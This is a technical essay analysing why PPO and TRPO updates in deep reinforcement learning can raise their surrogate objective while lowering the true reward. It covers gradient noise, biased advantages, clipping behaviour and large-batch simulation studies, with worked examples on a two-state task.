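Engstrom and colleagues, largely the same team, released code with their companion paper. They describe it as covering the results in that paper, which do not include the landscapes. Their settings also differ somewhat from those in the landscape study. On Humanoid, for example, their PPO agents used a policy learning rate of 0.00015 instead of 0.00025. Rerunning their configuration would therefore not reproduce the same updates exactly.

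For PPO on Hopper at the third checkpoint, the axis labels, taken at face value, mean that the plots for the two batch sizes show different policies. The true-reward labels run from 500 to 1,250 for the step from 2,000 pairs but lie around 150 for the step from a million. The unaltered policy belongs at the origin of both plots, so the two ranges should overlap if that policy is the same. The policies perhaps come from agents trained with different batch sizes, but the caption mentions only a difference in the number of pairs "used in the update step". If the policies do differ, the large-batch result still shows that PPO's steps can lower the reward when data are plentiful, but it would not show what more data would have done for the small-batch agent at that checkpoint.

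### Which surrogate do the plots show?

According to the captions, the plotted surrogate is "the actual function optimized" by the algorithm at each step. This suggests that Ilyas and colleagues evaluated it on the same batch that produced the step, though they do not say so explicitly.

On that reading, the surrogate is almost certain to rise along the step, because PPO's step is optimized to raise it on those pairs and TRPO's line search rejects any step that doesn't. A rise in the surrogate is weak evidence for the same reason as a rise in a model's score on its own training data. The model may have learned something general, or it may have fitted the accidents of the sample. The reward plot is therefore the informative part of each comparison.

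A third plot could separate these two cases by evaluating the surrogate along the same step on a fresh batch from the old policy. If the surrogate fell along with the reward, the step had fitted noise in the original 2,000 pairs. If the surrogate rose while the reward fell, the two would be diverging for some other reason. The published landscapes do not include this test. It matters less with a million pairs, because the surrogate should be similar from one batch to another, unless PPO takes enough gradient steps to fit the noise even in a batch that large.

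The surrogate plots for PPO on Humanoid are consistent with the idea that small batches exaggerate the gain. At the second checkpoint, the surrogate axis is labeled up to 0.8 for the step computed from 2,000 state-action pairs, but only up to 0.016 for the step computed from a million. The two steps may also differ in length, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

The value of 0.8 is also puzzling because it is higher than the clipped surrogate can reach under the study's formulas. Those formulas rescale the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each term of the clipped surrogate is at most A + ε|A|, where A is the advantage. Since A averages zero and |A| averages at most one, the surrogate cannot exceed ε, which was 0.2. An axis that runs to 0.8 suggests that the plotted function left out the clip or used advantages on another scale. If it left out the clip,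 part of the plotted rise would lie where the clipped surrogate, which PPO maximizes, is flat or falling.

### What two directions can reveal

Along the x-axis, each plot shows how the reward changes when the algorithm makes its update. It cannot show whether a step in another direction would have been better, or how the reward varies along the curved path that PPO's parameters took.

The distance along the axis also matters, because only the point one step from the origin corresponds to the policy the algorithm would adopt. Ilyas and colleagues describe directions in which the reward falls, but they do not tabulate the reward at exactly one step or the distance at which it drops below its starting value. In the two-state task, one clipped update raises the reward, but going more than 15 times as far in the same direction takes it below its starting value. A plot that extended far enough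 would show the surrogate rising and the reward falling, even though the actual update raised the reward.

The ranges on the reward axes roughly indicate how much the reward changes, but they combine changes along the step direction and the random direction. On Hopper at the fourth checkpoint, with the step computed from a million pairs, PPO's reward axis runs from 100 to 900, while the surrogate axis runs only from 0 to 0.0008. Part of the reward range may come from the random direction, which extends much further from the current policy than a single update does.

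How often the reversal occurs is unknown. Ilyas and colleagues say "often" and "consistently" but give no count. Excluding the first checkpoint, the appendix has 18 small-batch comparisons across both algorithms and all three tasks, and nine large-batch comparisons for PPO. The checkpoints are evenly spaced, so the team probably didn't pick them for their dramatic plots. But even if all nine PPO plots showed a reversal and were independent, they would be consistent with a true frequency as low as 72 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They are probably not independent, since several may come from the same training run.

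Counting the updates that lower the reward would not require full landscapes. One could measure the reward just before and after each of several hundred updates, using many episodes each time, and report the share of updates that lowered it and by how much. The size of the drops matters as much as their frequency.

### Two versions of the paper

The first version appeared on 6 November 2018 as *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* The version published at ICLR 2020 has a less provocative title, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, but a more specific abstract. The 2018 abstract stated in general terms that the algorithms often deviate from the framework behind them. The 2020 abstract lists specific failures, starting with the surrogate's failure to match the true reward landscape.

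The 2020 version also omits the 2018 section on trust regions, which measured how far successive policies move apart. Engstrom and colleagues covered that subject in the companion paper at the same conference. Their finding for PPO without code-level optimisations differs from the 2018 finding, and they do not explain the change.

The companion paper's acknowledgements thank Chloe Hsu for identifying a bug in its "initial implementation" of PPO and TRPO. The paper does not describe the bug or list the experiments it affected, so the acknowledgement doesn't justify dismissing any particular landscape plot from 2018. It is a good reason, though, to cite the figures from the 2020 version and to check any claim that rests only on the 2018 version.

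## How noisy are the estimates behind each update?

With about 2,000 state-action pairs, the gradient estimate behind a PPO or TRPO update often bears little resemblance to the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues measured this on the same three robot tasks used for the landscapes. Recent work in simulation uses about 50 to 130,000 times as much data per update, which reduces the noise but does not always improve learning.

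### Agreement between gradient estimates

Ilyas and colleagues froze a policy, collected ten separate batches with it and computed the surrogate's gradient from each. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of estimates. In a second test they compared each of the ten estimates with a reference gradient from ten million pairs, which stood in for the true one. (An appendix caption gives about one million.)

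Both measures are low at 2,000 pairs. They fall as training goes on, are lowest on Humanoid, the hardest task, and are sometimes zero or negative. Even while agents are still improving, the estimates are "often virtually uncorrelated with the true gradient". Accurate estimates take many times more pairs than ordinary training uses.

The two measures have different scales. Suppose each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise whose squared length is k times that of the true gradient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between an estimate and the true gradient is then about 1/√(1 + k), while the cosine between two estimates is about 1/(1 + k), the square of the first. An estimate with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient therefore has a cosine of only about 0.01 to another estimate of the same quality. A cosine of 0.1 is still well above chance, since two random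 vectors with 29,000 components, the size of the Humanoid policy, typically have a cosine of about 0.006.

The same formula shows that the conflict over the reference gradient's sample size matters little. If 2,000 pairs give a cosine of 0.1, a million pairs give 0.91 and ten million give 0.99, so the smaller reference would lower the measured values by less than a tenth. A more important limit is that, according to the paper's formula, the reference uses the same kind of estimated advantages as the small batches. The tests therefore measure only noise. If the value network biased every estimate in the same direction, the reference would share the error and the tests would miss it.

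The 2018 version of the study also computed PPO's and TRPO's complete updates a hundred times from the same policy. On Walker2d and Humanoid, the average cosine similarity between these updates was often close to zero. PPO's ten passes over a batch cannot average out the noise because every pass uses the same state-action pairs.

A batch of 2,048 state-action pairs may hold only two long Hopper episodes, which is too few for an agent to learn much about which actions cause falls. A batch from a trained Humanoid agent holds about 20 episodes, yet Humanoid's gradient estimates agree with each other less than Hopper's do. Humanoid's policy sets 17 torques instead of three, and each torque adds its own randomness.

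### Wrong signs in the two-state task

The two-state task is small enough that we can calculate how often a noisy gradient points the wrong way. Its true reward is J = p − 2p², where p is the probability of going Right in either state. At p = 0.3, close to its value after the sixth exact update, the gradient is 1 − 4p = −0.2, so a good update should lower p.

Suppose the agent estimates this gradient in the simplest way, by multiplying each episode's total reward by the sum of the derivatives of its actions' log-probabilities. Each Right adds 1/p = 3.33 to that sum, and each Left adds −1/(1 − p) = −1.43.

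| Episode | Probability | Reward | Summed derivatives | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0 | −1.43 | 0 |
| Right, then Left | 0.21 | +1 | +1.90 | +1.90 |
| Right, then Right | 0.09 | −1 | +6.67 | −6.67 |

The average contribution is 0.21 × 1.905 − 0.09 × 6.667 = −0.2, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance per episode is 0.21 × 1.905² + 0.09 × 6.667² − 0.2² = 4.72. This gives a standard deviation of 2.17, about eleven times the gradient's magnitude.

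One bad episode (Right, Right) outweighs exactly 3.5 good ones (Right, Left). The estimate from a batch therefore has the wrong sign if the good episodes number more than 3.5 times the bad ones. In a batch of ten, this can happen in two main ways:

- no bad episode and at least one good one, with probability 0.91¹⁰ − 0.70¹⁰ = 0.361
- one bad episode and at least four good ones, with probability 0.051

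Two bad episodes would need eight good ones, which almost never happens. The total is 41 per cent. For larger batches, the normal approximation is good enough. The standard error is 2.17/√B for B episodes, or 0.217 for 100 episodes and 0.069 for 1,000. This puts the true gradient 0.92 and 2.9 standard errors below zero, respectively, so the estimate has the wrong sign in about 18 per cent of batches of 100 and 0.2 per cent of batches of 1,000.

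Most of the errors in small batches occur because a rare event is missing from the sample. More than a third of batches of ten episodes contain no bad episode, so they provide no evidence against going Right. Clipping limits the harm from a bad update but cannot correct its direction. If an update raises p to 0.36, the edge of the clipping range, the reward falls from 0.12 to 0.101.

### What the value network contributes

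An accurate value function would help in this task, but very little when batches are small. At p = 0.3, the exact values are 0.12 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Using them to compute one-step advantages, r + V(s′) − V(s), reduces the variance from 4.72 to 1.24. In batches of 100, the estimate then has the wrong sign about 2 per cent of the time instead of 18. In batches of ten, the rate only falls from 41 to 39 per cent, because the estimate from a batch with no bad episode still has the wrong sign.

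The improvement comes from replacing later rewards with the value function. If the agent only subtracts the same exact values from the rewards that follow each action, the variance rises to 7.24, so a baseline doesn't always reduce the noise.

PPO has to learn the value function. It trains the value network towards the old value plus the estimated advantage, so the target contains the network's own earlier prediction. With the study's settings, the target depends mostly on observed rewards for about the next 17 steps and mostly on the old network's predictions beyond that. The network can therefore fit its targets well even if its long-range predictions are wrong.

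Ilyas and colleagues found that, on held-out data from Walker2d, the value network predicted its own training targets closely but was off by about 50 per cent from the true values. On the training data, its error against the observed returns was also small, so part of the problem may be that the network generalises poorly to new trajectories. The 50 per cent figure probably overstates the network's error somewhat. The plots compare its predictions with returns, and if these come from single episodes, they vary even from the same state, so even a perfect network would show some error.

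Ilyas and colleagues compared gradient estimates that used three baselines: the agent's value network, no baseline, and a much better value function. They fitted the better function directly to returns from 5 million state-action pairs (500,000 in the 2018 version) collected with the current policy. It reduced the variance far more than the agent's network did, especially in small batches. At 2,000 pairs, estimates that used the agent's network agreed with each other only slightly more than estimates with no baseline. An agent couldn't use the better function in ordinary training, because fitting it takes five times as many pairs as a whole run in the original robot experiments.

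Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. The scale of the measurements may explain part of this contrast. When noise dominates, the cosine between two estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the noise variance. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 would look slight on a plot, but it would mean cutting that variance to a third, the same reduction as tripling the batch at every update. These numbers are illustrative, and Ilyas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

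### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a measure of how large a batch needs to be. Their gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is

𝓑 = (sum of the variances of the gradient's components, for one sample) / (squared length of the true gradient).

For a batch of B samples, the noise ratio k is 𝓑/B. McCandlish and colleagues derived how this ratio affects the expected progress from a single gradient step. The expected gain grows in proportion to the step size, but the curvature of the objective reduces it by an amount that grows with the square of the step size, and noise in the gradient makes this reduction larger. With the best step size, one step achieves a fraction 1/(1 + 𝓑/B) of the progress that an exact gradient would allow. This fraction is one half when B = 𝓑. Doubling the batch nearly doubles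 the progress per step when B is much smaller than 𝓑, but adds little when B is much larger.

The best step size shrinks by the same fraction. A step twice as long gains nothing on average, and a longer one does harm. In the two-state task, J is exactly quadratic, so we can check this. The noise scale at p = 0.3 is 4.72/0.04, or 118 episodes:

| Episodes per batch | Best step size | Share of the possible progress | Reward falls on average above a step size of |
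|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 8% | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 46% | 0.229 |
| 1,000 | 0.224 | 89% | 0.447 |
| Exact gradient | 0.250 | 100% | 0.500 |

A step size of 0.2 is therefore nearly ideal with 1,000 episodes and harmful with ten, although both estimates are right on average.

The noise scale usually grows during training, because the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum while the variance stays roughly the same. In the two-state task, the noise scale is 30 episodes at p = 0.1, 155 at p = 0.2 and about 3,400 at p = 0.24, near the optimum of 0.25. This is one reason to expect the decline that Ilyas and colleagues saw later in training, even if nothing is wrong with the algorithm.

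McCandlish and colleagues found the same growth in games. In seven Atari games, trained with a simpler policy-gradient method, the noise scale was between 100 and 1,000 frames early in training and averaged between 1,000 and 20,000 over the run. In the five-a-side version of Dota 2, a strategy game on which OpenAI trained agents with PPO, it was about 100,000 frames early on and averaged 24 million. A fixed batch size can therefore be larger than necessary at the start and far too small later. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) argues for small batches early, when the policy changes quickly, and large ones late.

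The noise scale predicts the largest useful batch only to within about a factor of ten. In one-against-one Dota, the useful batch reached 3 million frames, ten times the average noise scale. The simple form of the noise scale also counts noise in every direction equally, as do the cosine similarities of Ilyas and colleagues. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) found that PPO's objective curves much more sharply in a few directions than in the rest, so noise along those directions does more harm. For algorithms that learn values instead of following a policy gradient, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the noise scale and the best batch size.

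Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, extended the idea to estimators that are wrong on average. They model the expected cosine with the true gradient as

c / √(1 + 𝓑/B),

where c, the alignment, is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient. Larger batches reduce the second term but cannot raise the cosine above c. To measure both quantities, they used an unbiased reference gradient from about two million episodes, so their test also captures the errors that the 2018 test left out. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the formula predicted the cosine at six batch sizes with a median error of 0.003.

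One study compared PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value network and instead compares each episode's reward with the average over episodes from the same start. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 episodes when an episode lasted five steps to 4,032 when it lasted 200. In Pendulum, a simpler task, it rose from 13 to 533. A batch of 2,048 pairs holds only about ten episodes of 200 steps. With a noise scale of 4,032 and perfect alignment, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.05 for that batch. A cosine of 0.7 would require about 4,000 episodes, or 800,000 pairs. The estimator and the task differ from those in the 2018 study, but the result makes it less likely that that study's near-zero cosines came from a peculiarity of one team's code.

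As expected with a value network, PPO's estimates in HalfCheetah were always less well aligned than GRPO's but had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The more PPO relied on predicted values in place of observed rewards, the more alignment it lost as training went on. In the training results, PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every control setting except the shortest version of Pendulum, while GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest sizes. An imperfect value network is therefore most useful when samples are few, because its errors limit performance when there are many.

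Noise also dominates outside control tasks. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that when language models were trained with PPO using batches of size B, the length of the policy gradient shrank almost in proportion to 1/√B, as it would if the gradient were mostly noise.

### Larger batches in robot simulation

Simulators that run on graphics processors have made much larger batches easier to collect. The training setup in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs 4,096 copies of the environment at once and collects 24 steps from each. This gives 98,304 pairs per update, 48 times as many as in the 2018 study. The setup then takes only 20 gradient steps on them, each with a minibatch of 24,576 pairs.

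Pairs from different copies are much less dependent on one another than consecutive steps of one robot, so such a batch carries more information than one of the same size from a single robot. But 24 steps cover less than half a second of movement, and the advantage estimates have to rely on the value network for anything later. Running each copy for longer also enlarges the batch. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) compared this with adding copies for constrained policy optimisation, a relative of TRPO, and found that rewards tended to rise with batch size in both cases, but adding copies took less time.

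More copies do not always help PPO, however. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long PPO took to reach a 70 per cent success rate. On StackCube, where a robot arm stacks one cube on another, the gains levelled off beyond about 1,024 copies. When a humanoid had to carry a box, training became much slower at 6,144 copies.

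Bharthulwar and colleagues attribute the problem to the timing of the resets. If an episode lasts 100 steps, each update uses 25 steps from every copy, and all copies start together, then the first batch covers only the first quarter of the task, the second batch only the second quarter, and so on. Adding copies makes the gradient more precise for that quarter, but not for the task as a whole. When the researchers started the copies at different points of the episode, training time kept falling beyond 6,000 copies. Staggering the starts helps most when each copy runs for only a few steps between updates. On StackCube, it raised the final reward from 0.62 to 0.74 with eight steps per copy, but made no difference with 16. It also did little for a walking humanoid, because the copies fall over at different times and so soon reset at different times anyway.

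*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal et al., 2026) studies a different problem, in which PPO stops improving well below the best possible score. According to the paper, the surrogate built from a batch becomes a poor guide to the true objective late in training, and PPO moves too far on each noisy estimate. The policy then jumps around an optimum without settling, as the two-state policy does when the step size is too large.

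Beukman and colleagues tested this on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, using a variant of PPO that holds the policy close to an average of its recent versions. Agents whose performance had plateaued were still changing a lot at every update. When the researchers strengthened the pull towards earlier policies in a stalled run, the agent improved again and reached the same final level as agents trained with the stronger pull from the start. When they weakened it in a good run, performance dropped to the plateau. This is strong evidence that, on these tasks, the plateau was caused by the size of the updates rather than by a damaged network or a lack of useful data. Larger batches made a weak pull much less harmful, as expected from the noise-scale argument.

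The largest test used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. The standard setup runs 2,048 copies for 256 steps each, collecting about 524,000 pairs per update. That is 256 times the batch of the 2018 study, yet performance levelled off after fewer than ten billion steps and then began to fall. With just over a million copies, or 268 million pairs per update, performance kept improving for up to a trillion steps. Adding copies helped both by reducing noise and by making the policy move less per unit of experience. In a separate run with 8,192 copies, cutting the learning rate to a fifth also avoided the early plateau but made training too slow to be practical.

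How PPO divides a large batch also matters. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and taking more gradient steps. On difficult robot-hand tasks with 24,576 copies, PPO performed much better when they reduced the minibatch size from 98,304 pairs to 16,384. In Kinetix they used up to 8,192 minibatches per pass and eight passes, or about 65,000 gradient steps per update, and learning was slightly more sample-efficient than with an eighth as many. Taking many gradient steps on a large batch is therefore not harmful in itself. This weakens, but doesn't rule out, the idea that PPO's million-pair steps in the 2018 landscapes lowered the reward merely because there were too many of them. The Kinetix minibatches held about 33,000 pairs each, compared with 64 in the original PPO settings, so each gradient step was far less noisy.

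## What pulls the surrogate and the reward apart?

Sampling noise can explain why a PPO step computed from 2,000 state-action pairs lowers the reward. It explains much less when the step rests on a million pairs, where TRPO's steps mostly raised the reward and PPO's did not. The other candidate causes are:

- steps too long for a local approximation
- repeated passes that fit the noise in a batch
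- biased advantages
- clipping that fails to hold the policy close
- a training signal that differs from the plotted reward

Several of them can act in the same update, so each needs a test that changes it alone.

### Steps too long for the approximation

The surrogate's gradient becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the old one. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, the difference between the exact surrogate gradient and the true one is at most a constant times the distance from the old parameters. In the two-state task, the old policy goes Right with probability 0.1. If a new policy goes Right with probability p, the unclipped surrogate has slope 0.6 for every p and the reward has slope 1 − 4p, so the error in the slope is exactly 4(p − 0.1).

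Döring and colleagues therefore describe a PPO update as one correct gradient step followed by steps with growing bias. In their convergence bound for exact gradients, the error from this bias depends roughly on the square of the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. The error depends on how far the policy could move, so many tiny steps need not be worse than a few large ones. The extra steps need no new samples and can help when the learning rate is well below the ideal, but they only do harm if a single correct step already reaches the optimum.

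To test for this cause, one can measure the true reward at a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the computed step. If the reward rises and then falls, the step was too long. If it falls from the start, the direction was wrong and a shorter step would not help. For PPO, measuring the reward after 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps is also useful because it follows the path the algorithm took.

### Repeated passes over the same batch

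PPO makes ten passes over each batch, and each pass can fit the policy more closely to noise in the sample. A rough count suggests that the policy has enough parameters to fit this noise. The Humanoid policy has about 29,000 parameters, and a batch of 2,048 state-action pairs contains about 35,000 torques. A batch of a million pairs contains 17 million torques, while the number of parameters stays the same.

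Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared two ways of taking extra gradient steps on simulated robot tasks. When PPO made more passes over the newest batch, training collapsed in almost every setting. When it spread the same number of updates over a window of recent batches, training did not collapse. The older batches come from policies further from the current one and carry outdated advantage estimates, so they should make the surrogate less accurate. Training was still more stable with them, which suggests that fitting noise caused the collapse. However, many ratios for old samples start near or beyond the clipping limits, so the older batches may instead have prevented collapse by changing the policy less.

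Each extra pass in PPO trains both the policy and value networks, and some of the benefit comes from training the value network. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) trains the two separately and finds that a single policy pass is almost always optimal or close to it, whereas ordinary PPO did best with three passes. This suggests that PPO gains little from the later policy passes, but it does not show that they lower the reward. The single-pass result would also change with a very low learning rate.

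The direct test is to check after each pass whether the surrogate also rises on a fresh batch from the old policy.

### Biased advantages

More data reduces random errors in the advantages but not errors that the value network makes consistently. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, work out how much of the network's error reaches the gradient. An error in the value of the current state cancels, as any baseline does. Errors in the values of later states do not, and in long episodes their weights add up to

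γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ).

This is 0.83 at the 2018 study's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and zero at λ = 1. The value network was off by about half on held-out data, so the bias could be substantial. An error that is the same in every state would cancel, since it favours no action.

Döring and colleagues found another problem near the end of an episode. Generalised advantage estimation averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with shrinking weights. When only five steps remain, the longest available estimate also takes the weight of all the longer ones, which gives it 81 per cent of the total at λ = 0.95. Correcting the weights substantially improved results on Lunar Lander, where much depends on the final reward. If the episode really ends there, the longest estimate consists of observed rewards, so the problem is mainly extra noise. If the batch cuts the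 episode off, the estimate ends with a prediction from the value network and can be biased.

One could test whether biased advantages cause the divergence by recomputing a large-batch step with λ = 1, or with a value function fitted to several million pairs, and changing nothing else. Biased advantages were responsible if the new step raises the reward and the original lowers it.

### What clipping does after the first gradient step

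Clipping has no influence on the first gradient step, so in the two-state task an exact step of size 1 overshoots from p = 0.1 to p = 0.7, where J is −0.28. This is what each kind of sample contributes to the next step:

| Sample | Advantage | Ratio at p = 0.7 | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Right | +0.72 | 7 | none |
| State 1, Left | −0.08 | 0.33 | none |
| State 2, Right | −1.80 | 7 | lowers p |
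| State 2, Left | +0.20 | 0.33 | lowers p |

The samples from state 1 caused the jump, but they have now passed the clipping limits and have zero gradient. Only the samples from state 2 still lower p, and the old policy rarely reached that state, so the clipped surrogate's slope is −0.2, while the true slope is −1.8. Further steps of size 1 take p to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and then back up to 0.7. With this step size, whether the update helps depends on when it stops. After ten steps, the policy is at p = 0.5 and its average reward is 0, down from 0.08. After eleven, it would be at p = 0.3 with an average reward of 0.12.

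*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) describes the same behaviour as a penalty. It proves that the clipped surrogate has the same gradient as an unclipped surrogate with a KL penalty whose strength varies by sample. The penalty is zero until a sample passes the limit in the direction its advantage favours, then jumps to exactly the strength that cancels the sample's gradient. A stronger penalty would pull the policy back, which PPO's clip doesn't do. On five simulated robot tasks, the two versions gave indistinguishable training curves.

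In a neural network, other samples can keep pushing a clipped sample's ratio outwards. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) state in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this happens when the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves the ratio further out. They counted over a million samples and found that this happened in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. If these are percentages of the clipped samples, the batch gradient pulled most of the others back, which fits their view that clipping does restrain the policy, but not strictly. Momentum in the optimiser can also carry a ratio outwards after the sample's own gradient has vanished.

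Wang and colleagues tested a remedy called rollback, which makes the surrogate slope downwards beyond the limit instead of staying flat, so the sample's gradient moves the policy back. A version that applies rollback to the KL divergence learned faster than PPO and reached higher scores. To test whether the flat surrogate contributes to the divergence from the true reward, one could compute PPO steps with and without rollback from the same policy and the same large batch, then measure the reward of both.

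### How far do the policies move?

Engstrom and colleagues measured the size of policy updates on Humanoid for TRPO, standard PPO, and PPO-M, a version of PPO without the code-level optimisations. The largest probability ratio in a batch regularly exceeded 1 + ε for both versions of PPO. The average KL divergence stayed under control for both, judged against TRPO's limit of 0.07. It tended to rise during training for PPO-M, while for standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Measurements on held-out trajectories were similar.

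In November 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that PPO-M did not control the average KL divergence. They concluded that the code-level optimisations, not clipping, must have kept standard PPO within bounds. The 2020 result removes the basis for that conclusion. The agents in that result were trained with the best settings found, so better tuning may explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues argue that how far PPO moves the policy depends heavily on the optimiser.

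A large maximum ratio is weaker evidence of a bad update than it may seem. Suppose an update shifts the centre of a bell-curve policy, without changing its width, by enough to give a KL divergence of 0.07 in every state. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.37, about a quarter of all state-action pairs have a ratio above 1.2, and the largest ratio among 2,048 pairs is typically around 3.4. Keeping even the largest below 1.2 would require a divergence of about 0.0014, a fiftieth of the 0.07 that TRPO allows. So the ratios above 4 that Wang and colleagues found on almost all their tasks are higher than a TRPO-sized step would typically produce, but not wildly so. TRPO also exceeded the ratio limit in measurements by Engstrom and colleagues, yet its large-batch steps mostly raised the reward.

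In *Ordered Policy Optimization*, Cho and Xu (2026) prove that, in a control task with a simple bell-curve policy, only the old policy keeps the ratio within the clipping range for every state and action. They also construct an update that puts most ratios outside the range but still gives the surrogate estimate finite variance. In their analysis, the estimate's reliability depends on how often extremely large ratios occur.

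A ratio inside the clipping range does not guarantee a small policy change either. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 leaves the sampled ratio at 1, but its KL divergence from the old policy is about 1.2. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can be infinite in such cases. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which clipping blocks a small change in probability but allows a larger one. Raising an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which clipping blocks. Lowering another action's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.808, which clipping allows, although this change moves 19 times as much probability.

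### A theorem about a different objective

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem that the clipped objective has either a unique optimum, identical to that of the unclipped objective, or uncountably many optima, only one of which lies inside the clipping range. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that PPO's objective is "fundamentally unable to enforce a trust region".

But the objective in the theorem is the average of clip(ρ) times the advantage, without PPO's min, and this changes the result considerably. In the two-state task, the objective without the min has the same maximum value for every p from 0.28 to 1, so a policy that always goes Right counts as optimal even though it gets the worst possible reward, −1. At p = 0.7, all four kinds of sample have zero gradient, so none of them moves the policy back. PPO's actual surrogate has a single peak at p = 0.12. When Wang and colleagues trained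 with the objective without the min, it performed extremely badly.

A weaker form of the claim still holds. With the min, all ratios above 1.2 still score the same for a good action. In continuous control, a batch rarely contains the same state twice, so if the policy could set its probabilities freely in each state, very different policies could all maximize the surrogate. The proof assumes this freedom, but in a real policy network, changing the probabilities in one state usually changes them in others. The proof also shows only that distant optima exist. Whether gradient ascent reaches them depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

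### Replacements for the clip

Most recent proposals try to give the surrogate a peak near the old policy. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, prove a lower bound on improvement that penalises the squared change in action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits. They replace the clip with a smooth penalty derived from this bound. An exact version of their update never lowers the reward. Their practical version performs about as well as PPO, and they do not claim it is better.

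Cho and Xu instead sort the ratios in each minibatch and give the most extreme samples their own limits. A quadratic penalty pulls each ratio back when it passes its limit. On six simulated robot tasks, their method was among the strongest they compared, and on Atari it often matched or beat another method with a similar penalty.

Keeping the new policy closer to the old one does not always improve training. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) compares PPO with a variant that clips the square root of the ratio. On Mountain Car, with batches of 8,192 pairs and a learning rate of 0.0003, PPO ended with a return of −15.1 at a clipping range of 0.2 and 92.6 at 0.5, while the variant ended with 21.1 at 0.2 and −99.6 at 0.5. These are final scores from one small task, so they are weak evidence about whether individual updates raised the reward. They do show that the effect of a clipping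 range depends on the rest of the algorithm.

None of these comparisons measures the true reward before and after single updates, so a higher final score could come from better individual steps, better exploration, or a luckier choice of learning rate.

### The rewards PPO trains on

The landscapes plot the total reward from the environment, but PPO trains on a scaled version. The standard code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number cannot change which of two policies is better, and the divisor should change slowly once training is well under way.

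Clipping the rewards can change which policy appears better. Suppose one policy collects a single reward of 20 and another collects two rewards of 8. The first is better, by 20 to 16, but if the code clips every reward at 10, the second appears better, by 16 to 10. The usual limits are ±5 or ±10. Rewards on these robot tasks may seldom reach them, because the code also divides each reward by the spread of a long sum of rewards. Logging the rewards would show how often they do.

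Normalising the advantages also affects the update. Subtracting their mean leaves the average gradient unchanged at the old policy. Once the policy has changed, the subtraction can matter, because it changes the sign of some small advantages and therefore the side on which clipping applies. Dividing by their standard deviation removes their scale, so the update doesn't get smaller even if all the advantages shrink to a hundredth of their former size.

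Discounting creates a more basic mismatch between the surrogate and the total reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 received 100 steps from now counts as 0.73, so PPO is trained to take an immediate reward of 1 instead, even though this lowers the total. On a walking task that gives a similar reward at every step, the discounted and total rewards will usually rise together.

One can test whether the training signal causes the divergence by rescoring the landscape runs with discounted, scaled and clipped rewards. This needs no new simulation if the individual rewards were saved. If the processed reward rises along a step while the total raw reward falls, PPO followed its training signal.

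### An update that is no function's gradient

PPO also applies the discount inconsistently. It discounts the rewards that follow an action but leaves out the outer weight γᵗ, a common practice that *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) describes. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

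Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 and the other ends the episode, both without reward. In state 2, one action pays +1 and the other nothing. Each state has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, which sets the probability of the first action to p₁ = σ(θ₁) or p₂ = σ(θ₂), where σ is the logistic function. The expected update without the outer weight is

F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂).

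When γ is below 1, F is not the gradient of any smooth function. If it were, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁, but the first is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the second is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

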